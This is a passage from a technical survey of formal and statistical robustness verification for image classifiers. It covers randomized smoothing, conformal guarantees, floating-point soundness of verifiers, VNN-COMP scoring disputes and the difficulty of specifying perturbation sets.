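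The set is hard to choose. Suppose someone cuts the two-neuron network just after its ReLUs. If the first part guarantees only that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each at most 2, the best lower bound the second part can prove on the margin is $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$, so the proof fails. If the first part guarantees that their sum is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds. The set must therefore capture enough of the connections between neurons, but keeping all of them brings back the memory problem. CoVeNN refines its assumptions step by step until they are accurate enough.

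Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 properties across 7 networks and report that it verified nearly seven times as many as the best existing verifiers, which therefore can have solved at most about 20. The comparison shows that memory was a serious obstacle for the chosen networks, but it does not measure speed in general. Dividing a network also does not reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, which still grows with the perturbation set.

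## Statistical certificates for large classifiers, 2019 to 2026

The verifiers described so far follow a set of images through the network layer by layer, and unstable ReLUs and memory limit how large that set can be. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many noisy copies of a photograph and picks the most common label. A theorem about the noise then guarantees that no small change to the photograph can alter that label. This works for a network of any size or design because it uses only the network's outputs. However, the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the network itself, and it has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples.

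### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$. For an image $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give when every input value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

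With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ is about 127 grey levels, so the noise hides most of the detail in a photograph.

Suppose that $f$ gives class A to at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and gives no other class to more than a share $p_B$. The theorem states that $g$ returns A for every image within L2 distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

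of the original. The inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.33 for 0.99. The other classes together get at most $1 - p_A$ of the votes, and using this value for $p_B$ simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p_A$ is 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues credit Lecuyer and colleagues with using smoothing to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier, but the earlier theorems gave smaller certified radii for the same votes.

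### Why the radius holds

Suppose there are two classes, and let $x + \delta$ be a changed copy of the photograph $x$. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud of points around it, and those of $x + \delta$ form an identical cloud around $x + \delta$. The classifier assigns class A to at least a share $p_A$ of the first cloud. The proof has to show that it also assigns A to more than half of the second.

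An adversary who could design $f$ would give class A to points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second, since these use up the required share at the least cost. At a point $z$, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and gives class A to everything on the side of $x$. For that side to contain a share $p_A$ of the first cloud, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from $x$. A wins more than half of the second cloud as long as its centre, $x + \delta$, has not reached the boundary, and this gives the radius.

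In the example, the boundary is 1.16 away. If an adversary moves the photograph by 1.0, A still gets at least $\Phi(2.33 - 2)$, or about 63 percent, of the votes.

The same construction shows that the theorem cannot be improved without knowing more about $f$. For any change $\delta$ longer than $R$, some base classifier has exactly the observed vote shares at $x$ and a different winning class at $x + \delta$.

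### The limit set by sampling

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run the classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on that class's share. With probability at least 0.999, the bound is below the true share. A bound of 0.99 requires the classifier to assign about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to that class. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

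Even when all samples agree, their number limits the radius. If the true share were $p$, all $n$ samples would agree with probability $p^n$, so at a failure probability of $\alpha$ the best lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 100,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.001$, this bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81 times $\sigma$, or about 1.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. A radius of 2.5 at the same noise level would need 24 million samples, all in agreement.

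More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. Ordinary training does not prepare a network for noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy in percent at several L2 radii. At a radius of 1.0, an adversary could change either one input value from black to white or 1,000 values by about 8 grey levels each.

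| Year | Base classifier | Noisy copies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| 2022 | Denoiser and BEiT large | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| 2025 | Denoiser and fine-tuned BEiT-v2 base | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The 2019 results are from Cohen and colleagues, who tested 500 images and needed 110 seconds for each on one graphics card.

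Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. The 2022 system reaches 71.1 percent at radius 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$, but at that noise level 10,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only 0.8, so its certified accuracy at 1.0 is zero. With $\sigma = 1$ it can certify a radius of 3.0, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs falls from 82.8 to 60.0 percent. (Cohen and colleagues list $\sigma = 0.5$ as the best noise level for radius 2.0. This must be a slip, since their own formula limits the radius to 1.9 there.)

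### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, works with a classifier that was not trained on noisy images. A second network removes the noise from each noisy copy of the image before it is classified. The theorem still applies because the two networks together form the base classifier. With a specially trained denoiser, the method reached a certified accuracy of 33 percent at radius 0.5.

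Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a released diffusion model instead. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so they learn to denoise at every noise level. Carlini and colleagues picked the step that matched their $\sigma$ and ran the model once per copy. Running all the steps made sharper images but often added details that changed the class.

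Training the denoiser on many noise levels improved accuracy even when the test used only one. On CIFAR-10 images with noise level $\sigma = 0.5$, an ordinary classifier was 60.1 percent accurate when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3 percent accurate when the denoiser was trained on the full range.

The ImageNet system of Carlini and colleagues had 552 million parameters in the denoiser and 305 million in the classifier. They report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32, but no total time for a certificate. Processing 10,000 copies would take about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch, which is more plausible, or more than four hours if it covers a single copy. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) measured 52 minutes per image for DensePure,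 a related method that needs more denoising steps.

The new system loses its advantage over earlier methods by a radius of 1.5. The best earlier method certified 39.8 percent of images at 1.5 and 30.4 percent at 2.0, slightly more than the new system, and 23.4 percent at 3.0, which was well ahead. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds false details when the noise is strong. The number of samples may also matter. To certify a radius of 3.0 at $\sigma = 1$, at most 3 of 10,000 votes can go to other classes, but with 100,000 votes about 100 can.

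Denoising also leaves errors at lower noise levels. The denoised image equals the original plus $\sigma$ times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise, so the classifier receives images slightly unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by searching for the noise that most confuses the classifier after denoising and training the classifier on the resulting images. At radius 3.0, certified accuracy was 13 percent without fine-tuning, 22 percent after fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images and 29 percent with the paper's method, so ordinary fine-tuning accounted for more than half of the gain.

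They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74 percent at radius 0.5 has a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points. The difference from Carlini and colleagues' 71.1 percent could easily be due to chance, but the difference at radius 3.0 is too large for that. They don't report the time per image, but it is probably similar to that of the 2022 system because they use the same denoiser with a smaller classifier.

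Other recent work has tried to reduce this computation. Lei and colleagues trained a single network to classify noisy images directly, by teaching it to represent a photograph the same way at neighbouring noise levels. They report certified accuracy 5.3 percent higher on average than Carlini and colleagues', with an 85th of the computation at inference. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. The method approximates the network as linear near the image and works out how the noise affects the output, and the paper claims a speed-up of nearly ten times. The theorem needs a true lower bound on the vote share, but noise this strong can take an image well outside the region where a linear approximation is accurate. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, and the value of the speed-up depends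 on whether they are.

### What the certificate covers

VGG16 could also be the base classifier, most easily with a denoiser in front of it. The certificate would then cover the combination of noise, denoiser, VGG16 and vote. It would not show that VGG16 alone classifies the photograph or nearby images correctly.

The samples almost never fall inside the certified ball. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 150,528 input values, a typical noisy copy is $0.5 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 194, away from the photograph, while the certified radius in the example is 1.16. The samples therefore give almost no information about how VGG16 behaves on images within the ball. Smoothing covers much larger perturbation sets than the line segments of 2020, but it does not replace the earlier VGG16 proofs, because those concern the released network itself.

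A certificate also shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, and that answer can be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify balls around adversarial images, and the smoothed classifier returns the wrong class everywhere in those balls. Certified accuracy counts only test images that the classifier labels correctly, but there are no correct labels to check against when the system is in use.

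The program that runs in practice approximates the smoothed classifier $g$, because it also has to estimate the vote. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12 percent of ImageNet images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. An adversary can choose a change just inside the certified radius that makes the vote nearly even. The smoothed classifier still gives the right answer there, but the program often abstains.

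*LipNeXt* (2026) trains large networks whose outputs provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate, which makes its certificates deterministic. It argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because a smoothing procedure can certify an image that is not robust. It argues that even an error rate below 0.1 percent is too high, and that lowering the rate would take many more samples.

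The chance that a certificate is wrong is a weaker objection than it sounds. For a unanimous vote, doubling the number of samples lowers the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million with no loss of radius, because $0.000001^{1/2n} = 0.001^{1/n}$. If the number of samples stays at 100,000, the same reduction in failure probability shrinks the radius by only about 5 percent. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depends little on the chosen failure probability. The probability never reaches zero, so smoothing cannot give an absolute guarantee. For most uses, a stronger objection is that smoothing needs thousands of network runs per image.

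### From L2 balls to pixel boxes

The deterministic verifiers mostly prove properties of L-infinity boxes, and an L2 ball contains only a small box when the input has many values. If each of $d$ values changes by $r$, the L2 length of the change is $r\sqrt{d}$, so the largest box inside a ball of radius $R$ has radius $R/\sqrt{d}$. For a VGG16 input, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so a ball of radius 0.5 contains a box of only a third of a grey level. The only eight-bit image in this box is the original photograph, although the ball contains many others.

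The radius must be at least 1.52 to cover a box of one full grey level. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified a radius of 2.0 for 40 of their 100 test images, so on those images the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same throughout the one-level box, even when all 150,528 values vary.

This method cannot practically certify larger boxes. A box of 8 grey levels, a common choice for small CIFAR-10 images, would need an L2 radius of 12.2 on an ImageNet photograph. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, $\sigma$ would need to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white. Better training cannot remove this limit, because the vote shares alone cannot prove robustness outside the L2 ball.

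Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Enlarging a 56 by 56 image to 224 by 224 gives it 16 times as many values, which divides the box radius by 4 at a fixed $\sigma$. But averaging each 4 by 4 block divides the noise by 4, so a suitable classifier could tolerate a $\sigma$ four times as large, which would leave the box radius unchanged.

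Different types of noise give guarantees for different distances. Uniform noise works well for L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes, including balls stretched in some directions, and a series of negative results. For L-infinity distance, theorists have mainly proved limits, and *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites a paper whose title describes the difficulty as a "curse of dimensionality".

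### Most inputs and every input

NNV, the toolbox used for the 2020 VGG proofs, now also offers a statistical method that applies to the network itself, without smoothing. The method is based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of past results to calculate a range that will probably contain the next one.

A simple version for one photograph starts with a probability distribution over the perturbation set, such as one that draws each pixel value uniformly from its interval. The method draws 999 images, runs the network on each and records the lowest margin, say 0.97. If one more image is drawn from the same distribution, all 1,000 are equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the new one falls below the recorded minimum with probability at most 1 in 1,000. The argument needs no assumptions about the network. To bound all the scores at once, the method can rank the samples by how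 far their scores are from typical values.

This probability is an average over all possible samples, and one unlucky sample could give a worse bound. A larger sample allows a stronger statement. If 0.1 percent or more of the distribution were unsafe, the probability that 6,905 random draws would all be safe is below 0.001. So if they are all safe, there is 99.9 percent confidence that less than 0.1 percent of the distribution is unsafe. But a box of one grey level around an ImageNet photograph contains so many eight-bit images that 0.1 percent of them is still a number with 71,818 digits.

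Adversarial images can be far rarer than one in a thousand. Suppose a network's margin is the weighted sum used earlier to explain adversarial examples, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, plus a constant that makes the margin 1.0 on the photograph. If each value can vary by up to one grey level, a random image from the box typically changes the margin by only about 0.009. The chance that such an image brings the margin down to zero is less than 1 in $10^{900}$. Almost every image in the box is therefore safe, and sampling will in practice never find a counterexample, but an adversary can produce one by changing 25,500 of the values, about a sixth of them, by one grey level each in the harmful direction.

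Randomized smoothing handles the same network correctly. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear classifier the smoothed and base classifiers agree, and that the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary if the vote shares are exact. Here that distance is $1.0 / (0.01 \times 388)$, or about 0.26. With $\sigma = 0.25$, about 85 percent of the noisy copies get the right class, which gives the same radius. The corners of the box are 1.52 from the image, so smoothing doesn't certify the box. Conformal prediction also draws random samples, but its guarantee applies only to images drawn at random. Smoothing uses its samples only to estimate a vote share, and its theorem then covers every image in the ball, including any that an adversary chooses.

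The main reason to accept a probabilistic guarantee is that a stronger one may not be available. For VGG16, when every pixel can vary, the alternative may be an "unknown" verdict. In their description for Kaulen and colleagues' competition report, NNV's developers write that the conformal method scales better to larger networks and input sets but gives only probabilistic guarantees. VeriVITAL likewise recommends the method in its tutorial for cases where full reachability analysis is intractable.

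The weaker claim can also be enough if the changes are random and follow the chosen distribution, as some electronic noise might. It gives no protection against someone searching for a counterexample, and little assurance about changes that the distribution rarely or never produces.

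## Errors in the verifiers and in computer arithmetic, 2020 to 2026

Deterministic verifiers avoid the small chance of error that comes with random samples, but their proofs can still be wrong. The proofs concern a formula over the real numbers, with unlimited precision, whereas computers round nearly every result when they run a classifier or a verifier. A verifier can also contain bugs, and the classifier in a product may differ from the verified network.

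### Rounding and the order of addition

A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, it can therefore represent only even whole numbers. Suppose a neuron computes

$$s = (1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}.$$

The sum $s = 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$ is exactly 1. In single precision, $1 + 2^{24}$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so a program that adds from left to right gets 0, while one that computes $1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24})$ gets 1. If a classifier's margin is $2s - 1$, a proof in exact arithmetic shows that the margin is always 1, but a single-precision program that adds from left to right gets −1 and misclassifies every image.

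Ordinary training does not produce weights this large, so rounding errors in ordinarily trained networks are much smaller. When a program adds $n$ products, in any order, the error is at most about $n \times 2^{-24}$ times the sum of their absolute values. Each neuron in VGG16's first fully connected layer adds 25,088 products, so the error could in theory reach 0.15 percent of that sum. Most of the errors cancel, so the total is typically nearer 0.001 percent.

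The order of addition varies because graphics processors divide a long sum among many small units and then combine the parts. Kaulen and colleagues saw this effect in the 2025 competition when they replayed the same counterexample on different hardware and sometimes got different outputs. An image could therefore violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

### The program around the network

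Changes to the weights or the input image can be far larger than rounding errors. Many devices run networks with eight-bit weights to save memory and power. If a layer's weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, eight bits divide this range into steps of about 0.004, so rounding to the nearest step can change a weight by about 0.002. That is more than 100,000 times the error from storing the weight in single precision. The network with eight-bit weights is therefore a different network and needs its own proof. Many of these networks also round the values that pass between layers, which adds a staircase function that the verifier must handle.

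A proof for VGG16 starts from 150,528 numbers, but a camera usually supplies a compressed file with millions of pixels, which other software decodes, shrinks and crops. The results can differ by a grey level between decoders, and by many grey levels along sharp edges between shrinking methods. If developers verify a box of one grey level around the output of one program and the product uses another, the product's image may lie outside the box before anyone has tampered with it. The proof is then still true but doesn't cover that image. Developers can avoid this by taking the central image from the product's own software. They could also verify the shrinking step, since it is usually a weighted average and can be treated as another linear layer.

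### Networks and photographs that fool a verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to obtain false proofs of robustness. They searched for images that MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier, wrongly certified as robust for a pretrained network. They also obtained false proofs from an incomplete verifier, which computes only a lower bound on the margin, but for this they constructed the network's architecture and weights themselves.

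It may be harder to make an incomplete verifier produce a false proof because its bounds are loose. Suppose the constant in the two-neuron network makes the smallest margin −0.0000001, so the network is just short of robust. An exact solver has to distinguish this margin from zero, but such solvers commonly accept constraints that are off by a millionth. Linear bounds put the margin at about −1, so rounding would have to shift it by about 1 to produce a false proof. Branch and bound gradually removes this protection as it tightens the bounds.

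For an ordinary network, then, rounding matters only if the smallest margin in the perturbation set is almost zero. Someone looking for a false proof can arrange this, for example by gradually dimming a photograph until the verifier only just accepts it.

A malicious designer can fool a verifier even without a near tie. Zombori and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that sums like the one for $s$ can hide a backdoor that MIPVerify misses. They also found that tiny random changes to the weights disable this particular attack. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks whose backdoor depends on the order of operations. On two such designs, MIPVerify reported a robust accuracy of 97 percent and missed the backdoor completely.

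### Safer rounding

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations with outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, this bounds $1 + 2^{24}$ between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24} + 2$, so $s$ lies between 0 and 2. The margin $2s - 1$ then lies between −1 and 3, and the verifier correctly returns "unknown".

In double precision, however, the same verifier computes $s$ as exactly 1, so it has nothing to round and proves a property that the single-precision program violates. Outward rounding thus guarantees only the statement about real numbers. To cover the program too, the verifier must add an allowance for the program's own rounding, such as the limit of $n \times 2^{-24}$, which holds for every order of addition. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that verifiers model the arithmetic of both programs, either accurately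 or conservatively. The conservative option loosens the bounds, and in a deep network the allowances build up from layer to layer.

The developers of PyRAT, one of the competition tools, claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic. Their 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs, although the tool can also use GPUs.

### Hidden counterexamples

Programming errors in a verifier can be of any size, and most benchmarks expose them poorly because nobody knows the correct answers to the hard instances. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem by planting counterexamples. Its networks learn to misclassify a few chosen points and classify almost everything else correctly, so that attacks do not find the planted points. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

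The 2025 competition included a version with 50 instances, all of them false. Three tools have results.

| Tool | Reported as proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 12 | 30 | 8 |
| CORA | 18 | 0 | 32 |

α,β-CROWN's perfect result is weak evidence of its quality, because its own team proposed the benchmark and knew that every property was false. The 30 false proofs are errors no matter who proposed it. The benchmark's description attributes any such proof to a likely bug, but Kaulen and colleagues do not trace the causes. NeuralSAT and CORA had also solved all 100 instances of another test with known answers, which encodes logic puzzles as small ReLU networks. A verifier can evidently pass one test of this kind and fail another.

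### Two sets of scores

The competition's organisers normally detect a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample. Some counterexamples failed on other hardware, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice. In the first set of scores, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it. The second set allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

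The exact rule gave points to tools that contradicted each other. All 50 properties in SoundnessBench are false. Under the exact rule, α,β-CROWN earned full points for refuting all of them, while NeuralSAT and CORA earned points for claiming to prove 30 of them. The tolerant rule penalized all 30 claims. The absence of a penalty under the exact rule is therefore not evidence that a proof is correct.

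Under the tolerant rule, a correct proof can also count as an error, because the rule enlarges the set of allowed images. MetaRoom, a benchmark about camera movement, includes movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which may leave some pixel values with extremely narrow intervals. PyRAT reported 97 proofs on it, two of which counted as errors under the tolerant rule. Those two proofs may well be right if the counterexamples lay just outside the original intervals.

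Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a compromise for judging counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly within the stated set, and a fixed reference program computes the output. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so the verdict in a borderline case still depends on one implementation.

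Penalty totals are a poor measure of false proofs because they also include invalid counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties in 2026, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties that year on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, up from none in 2025. Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so the stricter check on inputs is a more likely cause than new errors in its proofs.

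### NNV's 190 proofs

The most striking difference between the two rules was in NNV's results on CIFAR-100. Under the exact rule, NNV came first, with 190 proofs and no penalties. α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 instances and refuted 29. NNV's 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN's 29 refutations total 219, so the two tools' results must conflict on at least 19 instances. Under the tolerant rule, NNV received exactly 19 penalties.

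α,β-CROWN's other ten counterexamples must then belong to the ten instances that NNV left undecided. In other words, NNV claimed a proof for every instance that α,β-CROWN had not refuted, including all 71 that α,β-CROWN could not decide.

Star sets are unlikely to have achieved this. In the same competition, NNV proved nothing on TinyImageNet, which uses a network of similar kind and size, or on VGG16. NNV's conformal method is the likely source of the 19 penalties, because random samples rarely include adversarial images and the method would therefore accept most properties, true or false. NNV's developers confirm that they entered this method and chose an approach for each benchmark, but they do not say on which benchmarks they used it, so this explanation is not confirmed.

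If so, the scoring treated a statistical estimate as a proof. The competition's rules have no category for properties that only probably hold. In 2026, NNV reported 93 proofs on CIFAR-100, fewer than α,β-CROWN's 127, and received no penalties.

### Proof certificates

Disagreements between tools would matter less if each proof came with evidence that a simple program could check. The two-neuron network shows what this evidence looks like. With the margin $3.5 - h_1 - h_2$ and the upper lines from linear bound propagation, a counterexample would have to satisfy

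$$h_1 + h_2 \ge 3.5, \qquad h_1 \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1, \qquad x_1 \le 1.$$

Adding the two bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3, so no counterexample exists. The certificate is a list of multipliers, one per inequality, and here every multiplier is 1. A checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms the contradiction. The Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever the inequalities have no solution.

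When the verifier splits ReLUs, the certificate becomes a tree with a list of multipliers for each final case. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) explains that the certificate also needs lists to justify the tighter bounds the verifier derived.

Proving a whole verifier correct is usually impractical because it is a large program written for speed, but a checker for its proofs can be small. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou. The checker rejected the multipliers for 77 final cases, although the verifier's overall conclusions were correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, and recommends a precise checker with its own proof of soundness. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports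 that a first certified checker has been built for Marabou's proofs, but that newer tools with probabilistic guarantees still lack certificates.

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) notes that the tool can produce certificates only with some of its features, so a user may have to give up others. Size is another obstacle for VGG16. A list with one eight-byte multiplier for each ReLU would take up 108 megabytes, and the tree needs at least one list for each final case. If every ReLU's bound also needed a full list, the total would be about 1.5 petabytes. Many of the multipliers would be zero, but a practical certificate would still have to be much more compact.

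This may be possible with linear bound propagation, because its bounds are valid for any permitted slopes and multipliers. A checker could take the values the verifier chose and recompute only the final bounds with outward rounding, without repeating the search.

The competition does not yet require certificates, so tools can score on VGG16 without supplying any. Its organisers called requiring them a longer-term goal in 2025 and again in 2026. A sound certificate checker would have rejected all 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench, because a false statement has no valid certificate. But it would not detect a difference between the network in the proof and the program in the product.

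### Which errors threaten a VGG16 proof

There is fairly good evidence that the 17 VGG16 proofs from 2025 did not result from programming errors. No tool was penalized on that benchmark under either scoring rule. nnenum also proved all but three of the properties. PyRAT proved most of them too, running on an ordinary processor, the setting for which its developers claim floating-point soundness.

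Rounding is a small risk for a typical photograph. The bell pepper from the 2020 experiments gives an idea of the scale, although the network was VGG19. Its margin fell from 0.109 at 95 percent of the attack to −0.009 at 98 percent. Suppose the margin falls steadily between those points and rounding can change it by 0.00001, which is about 20 single-precision steps for this image's scores. Rounding can then decide the label only along about 0.0005 percentage points of the attack.

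The risk from rounding is greater when researchers use an exact method to find the largest epsilon they can prove, because the search ends where the smallest margin is close to zero. With loose bounds, the true margin at the largest provable epsilon is usually well above zero. With an exact method, researchers can allow for rounding by reporting a slightly smaller epsilon.

Backdoors that exploit rounding errors are mainly a concern when a network comes from an untrusted source. Simonyan and Zisserman, who designed VGG16, had no reason to hide one in it.

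Using eight-bit weights or a different resizing program in the product is a more serious problem, because either can invalidate the proof for every photograph, including those with large margins. Both are also easier to detect, because developers can compare the product's weights and 150,528 input values with those the verifier used.

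## Writing a specification for changes in a scene, 2018 to 2026

Even a sound proof about the exact program in a product covers only the images in its perturbation set. Someone has to choose that set as part of the specification, the formal statement of which inputs a proof covers and which outputs it allows. Engineers could write specifications directly for the aircraft networks because the five inputs are physical quantities. For example, they could specify that "clear of conflict" is the wrong advice when another aircraft is directly ahead. They have no comparable formula for which arrays of 150,528 numbers show a pedestrian.

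*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls finding a suitable formal specification one of the biggest challenges in verifying neural networks. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write one for a task that mimics human perception. A formula that picked out every image of a pedestrian would itself be a perfect pedestrian classifier, which would make training a network unnecessary.

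Local robustness gets round the problem by borrowing a label. A person has labelled one photograph, and the specification assumes that the same label is right for every image in the set around it. If $O(x)$ is the label a person would give to image $x$, the argument has two parts:

$$\text{proved: } f(x) = y \text{ for every } x \in B_\epsilon(x_0), \qquad \text{assumed: } O(x) = y \text{ for every } x \in B_\epsilon(x_0).$$

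Here $f(x)$ is the class the network chooses. Only the two parts together show that the classifier is right throughout the set. A verifier can check the first part but not the second, because that would require the missing formula.

### What a pixel box leaves out and lets in

Suppose a photograph contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, and the camera turns just enough to shift the picture by one pixel. The shift is harmless, but it changes the values along the edge by 255 grey levels. An L-infinity box around the original photograph therefore needs a radius of 255 levels to contain the shifted one, and a box of that size contains every possible image, including pictures of other things.

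L2 distance has the same problem. If the edge runs the full height of a 224-pixel image, the shift changes 672 values and the L2 distance is about 26, with pixel values from 0 to 1. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird, at an L2 distance of only 19. The paper doesn't give the pixel scale, but on a scale of 0 to 255 a change of this length would be invisible. An L2 ball large enough to include the shifted edge is therefore also large enough to include the change from a goldfinch to a pineapple.

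The specifications in one VNN-COMP benchmark, on traffic sign recognition, cover only part of the problem that motivated it. Kaulen and colleagues report that its proposers cite the importance of traffic signs for road safety and name adversarial examples and occlusions as difficulties in recognising them. The specifications are pixel boxes with radii from 1 to 15, which address only the adversarial examples. α,β-CROWN refuted 43 of the 45 instances and left two undecided. The counterexamples are real, but they are little evidence of how the networks handle occlusion.

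### When the digit changes inside the box

Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption that a handwritten digit keeps its original label after any change within the allowed radius. For each test digit, they searched the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit towards it as far as the radius allowed. They also made some examples by hand in an image editor. A radius of 0.4 lets a black pixel rise to 0.4 and a white one fall to 0.6, which is enough to add faint strokes and fade existing ones.

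Forty people then labelled the results, which were mixed with ordinary digits. The table gives the share of examples for which at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

| L-infinity radius | How the examples were made | Share with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

They tested the 0.4 examples on a network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at that radius. On the 100 automatic examples, the network gave the original label 96 times, as a robust network should, but its label matched the people's only 63 times (the paper's introduction gives 60 percent). On the 50 handmade examples, it matched the people's label 12 percent of the time. The robustness proof is mathematically correct, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge, but the assumption about the labels is false.

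Training for large boxes can make this worse. On the automatically generated 0.4 examples that people judged to have changed class, an ordinary network agreed with people 51 percent of the time, while Binary-ABS, a network designed for robustness, agreed 8 percent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the digit collection doesn't expose the problem because its digits are so clean and centred that a network can learn to ignore changes that matter to people and still do well on the test set.

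The objection is weaker for photographs at the radii that verifiers can handle. A radius of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, but a box with a radius of one level around a photograph is very unlikely to contain an image of a different object. The problem may begin at around 16 levels, where other researchers have made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. For a network like VGG16, the images that pixel boxes leave out are a more serious problem.

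Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing a perfect measure of distance between images is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Under such a measure, every image of the same class would be closer to a given photograph than any image of another class, so one labelled photograph per class would be enough to classify every other image by choosing the nearest. Their result rules out a perfect distance, but a useful specification does not need one, because it only has to describe some changes that do not change the label.

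### Specifying the change instead of the object

Nobody needs a formula for cars to require that a car detector give the same answer when the car moves sideways. Seshia and colleagues call this semantic invariance. They also propose a more general form, which starts from a description $s$ of the scene, such as the positions of the cars and pedestrians and the shape of the road. A rendering function $R$ turns the description into an image, and the network $f$ must treat similar scenes alike:

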